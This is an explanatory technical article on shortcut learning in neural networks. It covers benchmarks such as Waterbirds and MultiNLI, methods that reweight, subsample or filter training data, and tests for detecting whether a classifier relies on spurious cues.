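# Changing the training data mixture to prevent shortcut learning: reweighting, filtering and restricting examples

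## What a shortcut is, and how training data can favour or defeat it

In machine learning, a shortcut is a rule that predicts the right label on most of the training data but fails in cases where the rule the model's designers intended still holds. Neural networks often learn shortcuts. A network is a function with a very large number of weights, which training adjusts until the outputs match the labels on a set of examples. Training doesn't specify how the network should arrive at those labels. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia based on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

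Engineers can work against shortcuts by changing the training data mixture, meaning which examples the network sees and how much each one counts. They can discard examples, repeat them, weight them more heavily, or fix the proportions of different kinds. Most of these methods depend on the small share of examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

### Rules, examples and groups

The intended solution is the rule that designers want a network to learn. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate how it differs from a shortcut with a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In their training images, the stars always sit at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: using the shape, counting the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or using the position. All three also work on new images of the same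 kind. People expect the network to use shape, but nothing in the training images indicates that shape is the intended rule. A simple network trained on these images learned position, and its accuracy fell to random guessing once stars and moons appeared elsewhere.

What counts as intended therefore depends on the purpose. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with birds. Scenery is a distraction when the aim is to sort them by bodily features, but when the aim is to sort them by habitat, scenery is the relevant evidence and plumage is the distraction. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds do spend more time near water) from those that data collection introduces, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures, though a network can exploit either kind.

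The bird example comes from Waterbirds, a convenient benchmark for explaining shortcuts because its makers controlled the correlation. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) and land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest) from another. The task is to label each bird as a waterbird (a seabird or waterfowl) or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background and 5% on the other.

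The shortcut here is to read the label off the background. An aligned example is one on which the shortcut and the intended solution give the same answer, such as a gull over the sea. A conflicting example is a correctly labelled one on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as a gull in a forest. A group consists of all examples with the same combination of label and shortcut attribute, so Waterbirds has four:

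| Training examples | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 (aligned) | 184 (conflicting) |
| Waterbird | 56 (conflicting) | 1,057 (aligned) |

These counts come from Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, and agree with the two figures that Sagawa and colleagues state, 4,795 examples in total and 56 waterbirds on land. (Another widely used table, in Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, has the same four numbers with the group names swapped.) The conflict share, the fraction of training examples that are conflicting, is (184 + 56) / 4,795, or 5.0%.

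Average accuracy hides a shortcut when the conflict share is this low. A rule based only on the background would be right on 95% of data mixed like the training set, and wrong on every landbird over water and every waterbird on land. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, in the ordinary way and measured 97.3% average accuracy on the test set and 60.0% in the worst group. If that group was the waterbirds on land, its 40% error rate lowered the average by less than half a percentage point, since those birds make up about 1.2% of the weight in the average. The network must have used the bird as well as the background, because the background alone would have given 0% in the worst group, but it did not use the bird reliably enough to avoid these errors.

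### Why the loss cannot separate two rules that agree

Standard training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation, searches for the weights θ that minimise the average loss over the n training examples:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label, and ℓ a penalty that grows as the network's output moves away from the label. Every example has the same weight, 1/n.

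Now take two settings of the weights, one that implements the shortcut and one that implements the intended solution. They incur the same penalty on every example where they give the same output, so any difference between their average losses comes from the examples where they conflict. If Waterbirds had no conflicting examples, as was the case with the stars and moons, the two losses would be identical under any reweighting of the examples, because every term in the difference would be zero.

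With 240 conflicting examples, the background rule has a higher loss than the intended rule. But a large network can also apply the background rule to most of the data and memorise each exception, which gives the same low training loss as the intended rule. The ResNet-50 of Sagawa and colleagues classified every training image correctly but misclassified 40% of new images from its worst group. Low training loss, even in every group, is therefore weak evidence about which rule a network has learned.

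### Why the simpler or more visible feature tends to win

*MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) notes that large networks often have several solutions with almost the same loss, and that the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) typically settles on a simple one. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. It is one of the usual explanations for why networks generalise, but it becomes a problem when the simplest predictive feature is the wrong one.

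Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed how strong the tendency can be. They made 50,000 training images by stacking a handwritten digit on a small colour photograph, so that a zero always went with a car and a one always with a truck. Either half predicts the label perfectly. After training, shuffling the digits across the images left the networks no better than chance at separating the two classes, while shuffling the photographs made no difference, so the networks had ignored the cars and trucks. In a synthetic version, the networks still relied only on the simple feature, even though it allowed at most 95% accuracy and the complex features allowed 100%. That result is relevant to Waterbirds, where the background also predicts the label correctly 95% of the time. But these datasets were designed with an unusually clean split between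 simple and complex features, and the 60% worst-group figure suggests that the preference for simple features is less absolute on photographs of birds.

Models can favour a shortcut for reasons other than its simplicity. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which cannot use complex features, on data with a core feature that tracked the label perfectly and a shortcut feature that had a correlation of 0.8 with it. The shortcut had four times the scale of the core feature, and larger inputs produce faster learning. The classifier relied mainly on the shortcut and used 1,200 columns of random noise to memorise the examples where the shortcut failed. The 2024 survey adds that noise in the relevant features can push a model towards the shortcut, and that on some datasets models prefer a shortcut that is no easier to learn.

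In one experiment on Waterbirds, the network learned the background first. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, trained a ResNet-50 and every few epochs (passes through the data) tested it on landbirds on land in three forms: the whole picture, the bird alone and the background alone. The scores for the background settled much sooner than the scores for the bird. Which feature a network learns first depends on the relative strength of the two and on the conflict share, as a later section explains.

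A recent theory gives the preference a price. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as data compression. A learner pays once for describing its rule, K bits, and then pays for each of N examples in proportion to how badly the rule predicts the label, D excess bits on average. The learner picks the rule with the smallest total, K + N·D. A simple shortcut has a small K and a large D, so it wins on small datasets. Setting the two totals equal gives the dataset size at which the intended solution takes over:

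$$N^{*}=\frac{K_{\text{intended}}-K_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}}-D_{\text{intended}}}$$

The denominator measures how much worse the shortcut predicts. With no conflicting examples it is zero, so no amount of data brings the change about. This helps explain why Geirhos and colleagues observed that shortcut opportunities do not disappear when datasets grow by orders of magnitude. More data of the same kind helps only if it contains conflicts, and rare conflicts make the required N very large. Marty and colleagues also predict an upper limit, beyond which there is enough data to favour an even more complicated rule, one that depends on identifying which environment an example came from and may fail in a new one. Their experiments, on coloured handwritten digits with a watermark, followed the predicted sequence of solutions. Real networks only approximate ideal compressors, and the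 theory explains the direction of the effect better than it gives a number for a new dataset.

### What each method changes in the formula

To change the mixture, give each example a weight $w_i$ of its own:

$$L_w(\theta)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

With all weights equal this is the average loss again. As Sagawa and colleagues point out, minimising a weighted loss on one distribution amounts to minimising the plain loss on another, in which each example is more or less frequent in proportion to its weight. So one can describe any choice of weights as a choice of mixture. For a single shortcut the simplest description has two parts, with q for the conflict share:

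$$P_q=(1-q)\,P_{\text{aligned}}+q\,P_{\text{conflicting}}$$

$$L_q(\theta)=(1-q)\,L_{\text{aligned}}(\theta)+q\,L_{\text{conflicting}}(\theta)$$

In Waterbirds q is 0.05, so an improvement on the conflicting examples counts for one nineteenth of an equal improvement on the aligned ones.

Upweighting multiplies the loss of chosen examples by a factor λ above one. Upweighting the conflicting examples raises their effective share from q to λq / (1 − q + λq), which is one half for Waterbirds when λ = 19. The four groups are still unbalanced at this setting, because landbirds on water outnumber waterbirds on land by more than three to one. Balancing the groups requires weights inversely proportional to group size, which give each waterbird on land as much weight as 62 landbirds on land.

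Resampling draws the chosen examples more often without changing the loss of each example. Hill and colleagues note that this is equivalent to upweighting in expectation. Individual training runs differ, because a rare image produces an occasional large step under upweighting and many ordinary steps under resampling.

Subsampling discards examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. On Waterbirds this leaves 56 images per group, or 224 of the original 4,795. The share of conflicting examples rises to one half, but the number of distinct conflicting examples falls from 240 to 112, because subsampling also discards 128 of the landbirds on water.

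Filtering removes examples by a score or a rule, which is equivalent to setting their weights to zero. Its effect on q depends on which examples it removes. A filter that discards high-loss examples because they are probably errors will tend to discard conflicting examples and strengthen the shortcut. Fazla and Hashemi retrained on 10% of Waterbirds, selecting examples either at random or by a common score that rises with the model's error. Worst-group accuracy was 39.9% with the lowest-scoring examples, 62.2% with a random tenth, and 88.1% with the highest-scoring examples. On MetaShift, another image benchmark, the highest-scoring tenth did far worse than a random tenth (35.2% against 66.0%), so keeping the hardest examples is not a safe general rule. Some filters instead select by problem size to stay within a network's capacity, meaning the largest problem it can solve exactly with some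 setting of its weights.

Stratified mixing splits the data into classes of example, and the engineer sets a fixed proportion of the training mixture to draw from each. With two classes, this means setting q directly, and q need not be one half.

The table applies each method to the Waterbirds training set. The percentages are effective shares, after weights or sampling rates.

| Method | Conflict share | Different conflicting examples | Different examples in all |
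|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 5% | 240 | 4,795 |
| Upweighting conflicting examples 19 times | 50% | 240 | 4,795 |
| Resampling them 19 times as often | 50% | 240 | 4,795 |
| Subsampling to equal groups | 50% | 112 | 224 |
| Filtering out all conflicting examples | 0% | 0 | 4,555 |
| Stratified mixing with q set to 0.2 | 20% | 240 | 4,795 |

No row has more than 240 different conflicting examples. Raising the weight or sampling rate of those images can make them count for more, but it adds no new images, and a network that has memorised all 240 has little left to learn from them at any weight.

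### What the methods take for granted

Most of these methods assume that the data contains conflicting examples and that their labels are correct. If there are no conflicting examples, there is nothing to upweight, and someone has to collect or manufacture them. Label errors matter more as the weights grow. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found that even Waterbirds has some landbirds labelled as waterbirds. Hill and colleagues mention these errors but kept the standard labels. A mislabelled landbird over water reinforces the shortcut, because the background predicts the wrong label and the bird does not. If the background is land, the image is among the 56 examples that group balancing weights most heavily, and its label contradicts both the bird and the background.

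Sagawa and colleagues could place a bird on any background they liked. Nobody has that freedom with the other three benchmarks that recur in this literature:

- CelebA: 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, to label as blond or not, with gender as the shortcut attribute and 1,387 blond men as the smallest group.
- MultiNLI: 206,175 training pairs of sentences, to label as contradiction, entailment or neither, with negation words such as "never" in the second sentence as the shortcut to "contradiction".
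- CivilComments: about 269,000 training comments from online forums, to label as toxic or not, with mentions of a demographic identity (gender, race or religion, for example) as the shortcut attribute.

The division into aligned and conflicting examples fits these three datasets less neatly than it fits Waterbirds. In CelebA, for example, 98% of the men are not blond, so "man" predicts "not blond", but "woman" does not predict "blond" because only 24% of the women are blond. For such data, the groups are more dependable than the division into aligned and conflicting examples.

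## Testing whether a network relies on a shortcut

A cue can correlate with the label in the training data without the network relying on it, so it makes sense to test the trained network before changing the mixture. For a suspected cue, the easiest test is to compare accuracies. Checking the direction of the errors is more precise, and editing the cue itself is the most demanding test. Finding unsuspected cues requires other methods, which mostly supply candidates for these tests.

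### Comparing accuracy on aligned and conflicting examples

The accuracy test requires examples in which someone has marked the suspected cue. These must be held out from training, because the network may have memorised its training examples. The test compares accuracy on aligned and conflicting examples one label at a time: waterbirds on water against waterbirds on land, then landbirds on land against landbirds on water. If the labels were mixed, a difference in accuracy could come from the background or from one kind of bird being harder to recognise.

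In *ShortcutProbe*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) measured 93.3% average and 80.3% worst-group accuracy for a ResNet-50 after standard training on Waterbirds. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays that they grouped by diagnosis, race and gender, average accuracy was 90.8% and worst-group accuracy was 22.0%. Their worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is far above the 60.0% reported by Sagawa and colleagues, so a result applies only to the network tested, and each new training run needs its own test. Accuracy measured on small groups is also noisy. With 50 conflicting examples and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points.

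Even a large, reliable gap doesn't confirm a shortcut, because the two sets of examples may differ in other ways. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) trained a network to detect enlarged hearts on X-rays, using a training set where every patient with the condition had a pacemaker. They measured how often the network ranked a random diseased scan above a random healthy one, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.98 on test scans with the same mixture and 0.58 on a balanced set. But if scans with pacemakers also tended to carry printed text markers, we couldn't tell from these scores whether the network was using the pacemakers or the markers.

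### Checking whether the errors follow the cue

Accuracy counts all errors equally. In MultiNLI, a network can mislabel an entailment pair as "neutral" or "contradiction", but only "contradiction" is consistent with relying on negation words. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), an automated procedure for finding and checking shortcuts in text classifiers, counts only the errors consistent with the shortcut. Its screening step uses counter-evidence, meaning examples that contain the cue but whose true label is not the one associated with it. A network that relies on the cue will predict the associated label too often on these examples.

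With ŷ for the predicted label, y for the true label and c for the label associated with the cue, the two rates to compare are:

$$r_{\text{present}}=P(\hat y=c\mid \text{cue present},\,y\neq c)$$

$$r_{\text{absent}}=P(\hat y=c\mid \text{cue absent},\,y\neq c)$$

Neither group should include examples whose true label is c. Otherwise even a perfect classifier would appear to rely on negation, because sentence pairs with negation are contradictions more often than pairs without it.

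Suppose that 200 held-out pairs contain a negation word but are not contradictions, and that the network calls 60 of them contradictions (30%). Among 1,000 pairs that have no negation word and are not contradictions either, it makes the same error 150 times (15%). The two-proportion z-test measures the difference against the variation one would expect by chance. It first pools the groups, which gives an overall rate of 210/1,200, or 0.175:

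$$z=\frac{0.30-0.15}{\sqrt{0.175\times0.825\times\left(\frac{1}{200}+\frac{1}{1000}\right)}}\approx 5.1$$

UNMASK uses a one-sided threshold of p < 0.01, which corresponds to z above 2.33, so it flags negation as a likely shortcut. The size of the difference matters as much as z, because z grows with the sample size. With 50,000 examples in each group, rates of 16% and 15% would give a z of about 4.4.

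The screen still compares different examples, and pairs with negation may be harder to judge or contain other words that push the network towards "contradiction". The screen was lenient in Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments. All ten candidate cues for MultiNLI passed it on both BERT and RoBERTa, two pretrained language models that they fine-tuned as classifiers. When they edited the cues out, they could confirm nine of the ten on BERT and only six on RoBERTa.

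A cue that doesn't pass the screen may still be harmful. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the screen on training data, where memorised exceptions can hide a shortcut, so held-out data is safer. The screen also tests only the cues that someone thought to name.

### Editing only the cue

You can test whether a cue causes a prediction by changing only the cue and seeing whether the prediction changes. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) did this with two image classifiers in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. About a fifth of the horse pictures in their dataset, PASCAL VOC 2007, had a source tag in a corner. Removing the tag greatly weakened the "horse" output of an older type of classifier, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from car to horse. Removing the tag hardly affected a deep network for the same task, which didn't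 depend on the tag even though the same correlation was present.

Most cues can't be cut out of an image so cleanly. Weng and colleagues edit the image with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. They add noise to an X-ray and then remove it, using a separate classifier that recognises pacemakers to guide each step towards an image without one. A mask, computed from the difference between the new image and the original, confines the change to a small region. They then run the disease classifier on both versions and compare its confidence.

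To check the method, they trained classifiers on data with a known amount of bias. The table shows the average absolute change in confidence after they added or removed the cue, for training sets in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive examples contained the cue.

| Task | Edited cue | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung | Chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
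| Malignant skin lesion | Ruler marks | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age, from a face | Smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The change grew with the bias in all four tasks, which is good evidence that the test measures what it should. Networks trained on balanced data still showed some change, so a small change does not prove that a network relies on a shortcut. For the pacemaker, the changes in the balanced case went both ways and almost cancelled out, with averages of 0.01 and 0.02 in size, whereas a shortcut moves predictions in a consistent direction. Editing in both directions is also useful, because the effects can differ. In the most biased chest-drain network, adding a drain shifted the confidence by 0.22 on average, while removing one shifted it by only 0.04.

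The main danger is that an edit may also alter the intended feature. An image generator learns correlations from its own training data, so when it removes the pacemaker it might also make the heart look healthier. The prediction would then change even if the network relied only on the heart. Weng and colleagues reduce this risk by using the mask and by training the pacemaker classifier only on diseased patients, but in some of the faces they show, more than the smile changed.

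For text, UNMASK has one language model rewrite the example without the cue. A program checks that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks that the true label still holds. The measure is the average change in the probability of the associated label between the original x and the edited version x′:

$$\overline{\Delta p}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[p(c\mid x_i')-p(c\mid x_i)\right]$$

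Ravuru and Srivastava count a cue as confirmed if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives p < 0.01. In BERT, removing negation words lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.9 points. Rewriting pairs that shared more than two words lowered the probability of "entailment" by 15.0 points.

These figures are probably somewhat too high. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted MultiNLI edits and found that five had changed the meaning, for example from "never" to "rarely". If one edit in ten changes the true label, and the model's probability rightly falls by 50 points on each of those, those edits alone add 5 points to the average. UNMASK also removes several cues at once when they occur together, so the change is an upper limit on what any single cue contributes.

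A cue may fail an editing test simply because too few examples were edited. The cue with the strongest correlation in the data was "always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence together with "never", "none" or "no" in the second, and it failed the test on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that the models don't use the cue, but the result seems inconclusive. The cue's average effect was 7.4 points, nearly as large as that of negation words, and it was tested on only 27 edited pairs, compared with 421 for negation.

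Editing the input also cannot show whether a cue is a shortcut. On CivilComments, the largest effect came from derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid", whose removal lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by about 67 points. An insult is arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, so a person has to decide whether the intended solution includes using such words.

### Finding a cue that nobody suspected

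UNMASK can also propose the cues. A language model reads batches of unlabelled training examples and writes each pattern it finds as a short program that returns true or false for any text. For MultiNLI this produced 625 candidates, and removing faulty and duplicate ones left 172. Statistical tests then kept the patterns that were associated with a label in both one part of the data and a held-out part, and the screen used the ten that scored highest.

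On CivilComments, human annotators had marked eight demographic identities. The procedure had no access to these annotations, but its ten patterns included words for every identity except "male" and "female". A simpler method that ranks single words by their association with the label found only insults. The programs can express a word list or a length limit, but not a topic or a style, so the procedure would miss a shortcut based on either of those.

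Images offer no such list of words. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), the method of Lapuschkin and colleagues, instead sorts pictures by where the network found its evidence. It has five steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for each picture, which gives every pixel a score for its contribution to the output. The technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the output and works backwards. Each neuron j divides its relevance $R_j$ among the neurons i that feed it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$, so that $R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}R_j$. The pixel scores add up to the output.
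2. Shrink the heatmaps to a common small size.
3. Link each heatmap to its nearest neighbours. A common measure of similarity between heatmaps $h_i$ and $h_j$ is $s_{ij}=\exp(-\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, where σ sets how quickly it falls with distance.
4. Look for clusters in this network of links through the eigenvalues of the matrix $I-D^{-1}S$, where S holds the similarities and D the total similarity of each heatmap to the others. Nearly separate clusters produce eigenvalues near zero, and a large jump to the next eigenvalue shows how many there are.
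5. Have a person look at examples from each cluster and decide what they have in common.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) coloured half of the handwritten zeros red and left all other digits white. The heatmaps for the zeros fell into two clusters, one for pictures that the network recognised by colour and one for those it recognised by shape.

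SpRAy found four clusters among the horse pictures: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, source tags in portrait pictures, and source tags in landscape pictures. It also revealed a shortcut that people had missed when they inspected heatmaps by hand. The deep network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding added at the edge of the picture to make it square. This padding was mostly plain blue for aeroplanes. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the shortcut by using a different kind of padding, which strongly changed the output. For larger collections, *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) projects the result of the spectral analysis onto a two-dimensional map so that a person can spot the clusters.

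SpRAy relies on differences between images of the same class. If every horse picture had a tag, the tag would not form its own cluster, and someone would have to notice that the heatmaps highlight the tag instead of the horse. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy struggles with complex features and very unequal group sizes. These problems also affect correction methods that take their group labels from SpRAy.

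Heatmaps can mislead. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models that demonstrably relied on a planted cue, then tested three kinds of explanation, including heatmaps. The explanations were ineffective when the user did not know the cue in advance, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heatmaps also sometimes pointed to a cue that the model did not use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, however, that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues. A suspicious cluster is still a reason to run an editing test, but a clean set of heatmaps is only weak evidence that there is no shortcut.

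ShortcutProbe does without heatmaps. It uses the network's internal representation, the list of numbers v that the last layer turns into a prediction. Take all held-out pictures that the network calls waterbirds, including some that are really landbirds. Whatever the two sets share that leads to the answer "waterbird" cannot be what defines a waterbird, so it may be a shortcut. Zheng and colleagues search for it with a matrix A of K columns, which span a small space of directions, and project each representation onto that space:

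$$s=A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}v$$

The method adjusts A until the last layer still predicts "waterbird" from s alone, both for pictures the network classified correctly and for those it got wrong. A second loss term keeps s close to v, and the rest of the network stays fixed. The method then retrains the last layer to classify the pictures correctly but do badly when it receives only s. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 80.3% to 90.8% without group labels.

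On CheXpert, the retraining also helped when the directions in A were random, so that improvement does not prove that s captured the shortcut. The premise can also fail, since a network may mistake a landbird for a waterbird because the two birds look alike, in which case the shared feature belongs to the bird. The directions are also unlabelled, so someone has to look at the pictures, guess whether the directions stand for water, a colour or a camera setting, and test the guess by editing the pictures.

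## How many conflicting examples it takes to change the learned solution

Once a test has confirmed a shortcut, the next step is to estimate how many conflicting examples the training data needs. Researchers have studied this by training the same classifier on versions of a dataset with different proportions of conflicting examples. The proportion needed ranges from none to half of the data. Much of this variation seems to come from how easily the network learns the intended feature compared with the shortcut.

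### Easy and hard features

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, measured this relationship directly. Their measure of how hard a feature is to extract is its minimum description length (MDL). To compute it, they train a classifier to detect the feature and give it the examples in successive blocks. Before the classifier trains on a block, they count the bits needed to encode the correct answers using its current predictions:

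$$\text{MDL}=\sum_{k}\sum_{i\in B_k}-\log_2 p_{k-1}(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Here $B_k$ is the k-th block, $y_i$ is the correct answer for example i (feature present or absent), and $p_{k-1}$ is the classifier trained on the earlier blocks. If the classifier learns the feature quickly, its predictions soon become confident and correct, and the total stays small. The relative extractability is the shortcut's MDL divided by the intended feature's MDL. A ratio above one means the intended feature is easier to extract.

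They first trained a small recurrent network on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. In the aligned sequences, the number 2 (the shortcut) appeared exactly when the intended rule held. They then replaced between 0.1% and 50% of the data with conflicting sequences, which contained a 2 but broke the rule. When the intended rule was that the sequence contains a 1, which is about as easy to detect as a 2 (290 bits against 360), a conflict share of 0.1%, or 200 sequences, was enough to bring the error to zero. When the rule was that the first and last numbers are equal, which took nearly 400,000 bits to detect, the network failed to adopt it even when a large part of the training data contradicted the shortcut.

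In the second experiment, pretrained language models of the time learned to tell grammatical English sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one version, the intended rule was that the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut was to accept any sentence with a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" is an aligned example. Changing "wound" to "wounds" makes it a conflicting one, because the sentence is now ungrammatical but "lawyer" is still singular. Lovering and colleagues built 20 such pairs of intended feature and shortcut. For each pair, they started with 2,000 training sentences, introduced conflicting ones at the same rates as before, and recorded the lowest rate at which the model's F-score, which combines precision and recall, exceeded 0.99.

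The models tended to need a smaller share of conflicting examples when the intended feature was easier relative to the shortcut. The rank correlation between relative ease and the share needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the intended feature was the easier one, the models learned it without any conflicting examples, since the preference for easier features then favoured the intended rule. Lovering and colleagues report in a later summary that a recurrent network built on fixed word vectors needed a conflict share of 50% for most of the tasks. That network was also weaker in general, and could learn only 11 of the 20 intended features even without a competing shortcut.

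BERT and T5 could learn each of the 20 intended features in isolation, so their failures when few training examples conflicted with the shortcut came from competition with it. An easy feature can keep a model from using a harder one that it is able to learn. The evidence is correlational, though, because Lovering and colleagues didn't vary how extractable a feature was while keeping everything else fixed. All their sentences also came from simple artificial grammars.

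These models are now several generations old, so the shares of conflicting examples they needed are weak evidence of what a current model would need. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) gives some support for the general pattern. It extends the test to models tuned with rewards instead of labels and finds that they favor features that are easier to extract.

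### A few hundred examples among several hundred thousand

Real datasets often contain a few conflicting examples by accident. Many models trained on MultiNLI learn to answer "entailment" when the second sentence repeats the words of the first. The HANS test set consists of sentence pairs with this overlap. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not entail "The manager saw the tourists".

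Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, looked for such pairs in the full MultiNLI training set of 393,000 pairs (the benchmark described earlier uses about half of these). They found 727, or 0.19%. Models trained on this data scored as follows on HANS, where guessing gives 50%:

| Model | Accuracy on HANS |
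|---|---|
| BERT base, without pretraining | 49.9% |
| BERT base | 62.5% |
| BERT large | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa base | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa large | 77.1% |

All five models were trained on the same conflicting examples, and the ones with more parameters or more pretraining learned more from them. To check that these examples were responsible, Tu and colleagues removed pairs that were not entailments, starting with those that had the highest word overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell steadily, and most of the pretrained models were close to chance once 6.4% had been removed. Removing the same number of random examples did not lower accuracy. Since 6.4% is many times more than 727 pairs, examples with high but incomplete overlap probably also worked against the shortcut. Counting only the pairs with complete overlap can therefore understate how much evidence against the shortcut a dataset contains.

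The same models did much worse on a second task, recognising whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The shortcut is to answer yes whenever the questions contain the same words, and 247 of the 364,000 training pairs (0.07%) contradict it. On PAWS, a test set of such pairs, the best model reached 42.6%, worse than guessing and barely above the 40.6% of BERT without pretraining.

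The smaller number of conflicts is only part of the explanation, because PAWS is also harder to learn. Tu and colleagues trained the models directly on 11,990 examples of each test set's type. All models quickly reached 100% on HANS, which is built from a few sentence templates, but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS even with the full set. PAWS sentences are more than twice as long on average (20.7 words against 9.2), and the difference in meaning often depends on which of two similar words comes first. If a model needs thousands of examples to learn a distinction when trained on those examples alone, 247 of them among several hundred thousand others are unlikely to be enough.

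Two experiments added conflicting examples to MultiNLI instead of removing them. McCoy and colleagues, who created HANS, report one of them in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). They retrained several models on MultiNLI plus new examples covering all 30 HANS sentence types. They then trained BERT without some of the types and tested it on those. BERT improved on some of the types it had not seen, so conflicting examples of one type can also weaken a shortcut on other types.

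The choice of conflicting examples mattered at least as much as their number in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020). Min and colleagues compared several ways of generating examples and added at most 1,215, about 0.3% of the training set. With one method, BERT correctly classified all the HANS pairs that swap subject and object, although the added sentences used different vocabulary. Accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84%. But most of the augmented models still scored below chance on the HANS pairs that were not entailments.

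### How few examples can install a shortcut

A network can pick up a new shortcut from far fewer examples. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, planted a visual pattern in a few training images of one class, for instance a small square in the corner of some zeros. They used three collections of 50,000 to 60,000 small images and planted the pattern in anywhere from one image to several thousand. Their measure is an editing test like those in the previous section. They add the pattern to each test image x and count how often the predicted probability of the target class c rises by more than a threshold ε:

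$$\text{score}=\text{fraction of test images with } p(c\mid x+\text{pattern})-p(c\mid x)>\varepsilon$$

ε is one divided by the number of classes, or 0.1 for ten digits. With the most visible pattern, random noise spread over the whole image, the score rose significantly with only one to three planted images. Small local patterns generally had a weaker effect.

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes, since a probability can rise by 0.1 without changing the answer. Yang and colleagues also measured accuracy on images of other classes with the pattern added. That accuracy began to drop further at around 10 to 100 planted images, or 0.02% to 0.2% of the training set. (The percentages in the paper's text are lower than these and don't match its counts.) Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed, so a standard evaluation would have missed the problem.

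Natural cues had a similar but less reliable effect. Yang and colleagues took a collection of photographs labelled by object and setting, removed every training image with one setting, such as autumn, and then put back a few that all showed the same object. Ten such images made a pretrained ResNet-50 significantly more likely to mistake other objects in that setting for that object, but only in five of nine trials.

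In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a small network to recognise dogs, ships and automobiles, with a coloured square in the corner of some of the dog images. They varied the proportion of dog images with the square, testing 17 values from 0% to 100%. As the proportion rose, the network soon began to mistake ships with the square for dogs, but it continued to recognise dogs without the square until nearly all the dogs in training had one.

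This difference makes sense if we treat the shortcut as two rules. A ship with a square would contradict the first rule, "square means dog", but the training data contained none at any proportion. Every dog without a square contradicts the second rule, "no square means no dog", and there were many of these dogs until the proportion became extreme. Changing a rule takes examples that contradict that particular rule, so adding more dogs without squares would have done little to stop the network from mistaking ships with squares for dogs.

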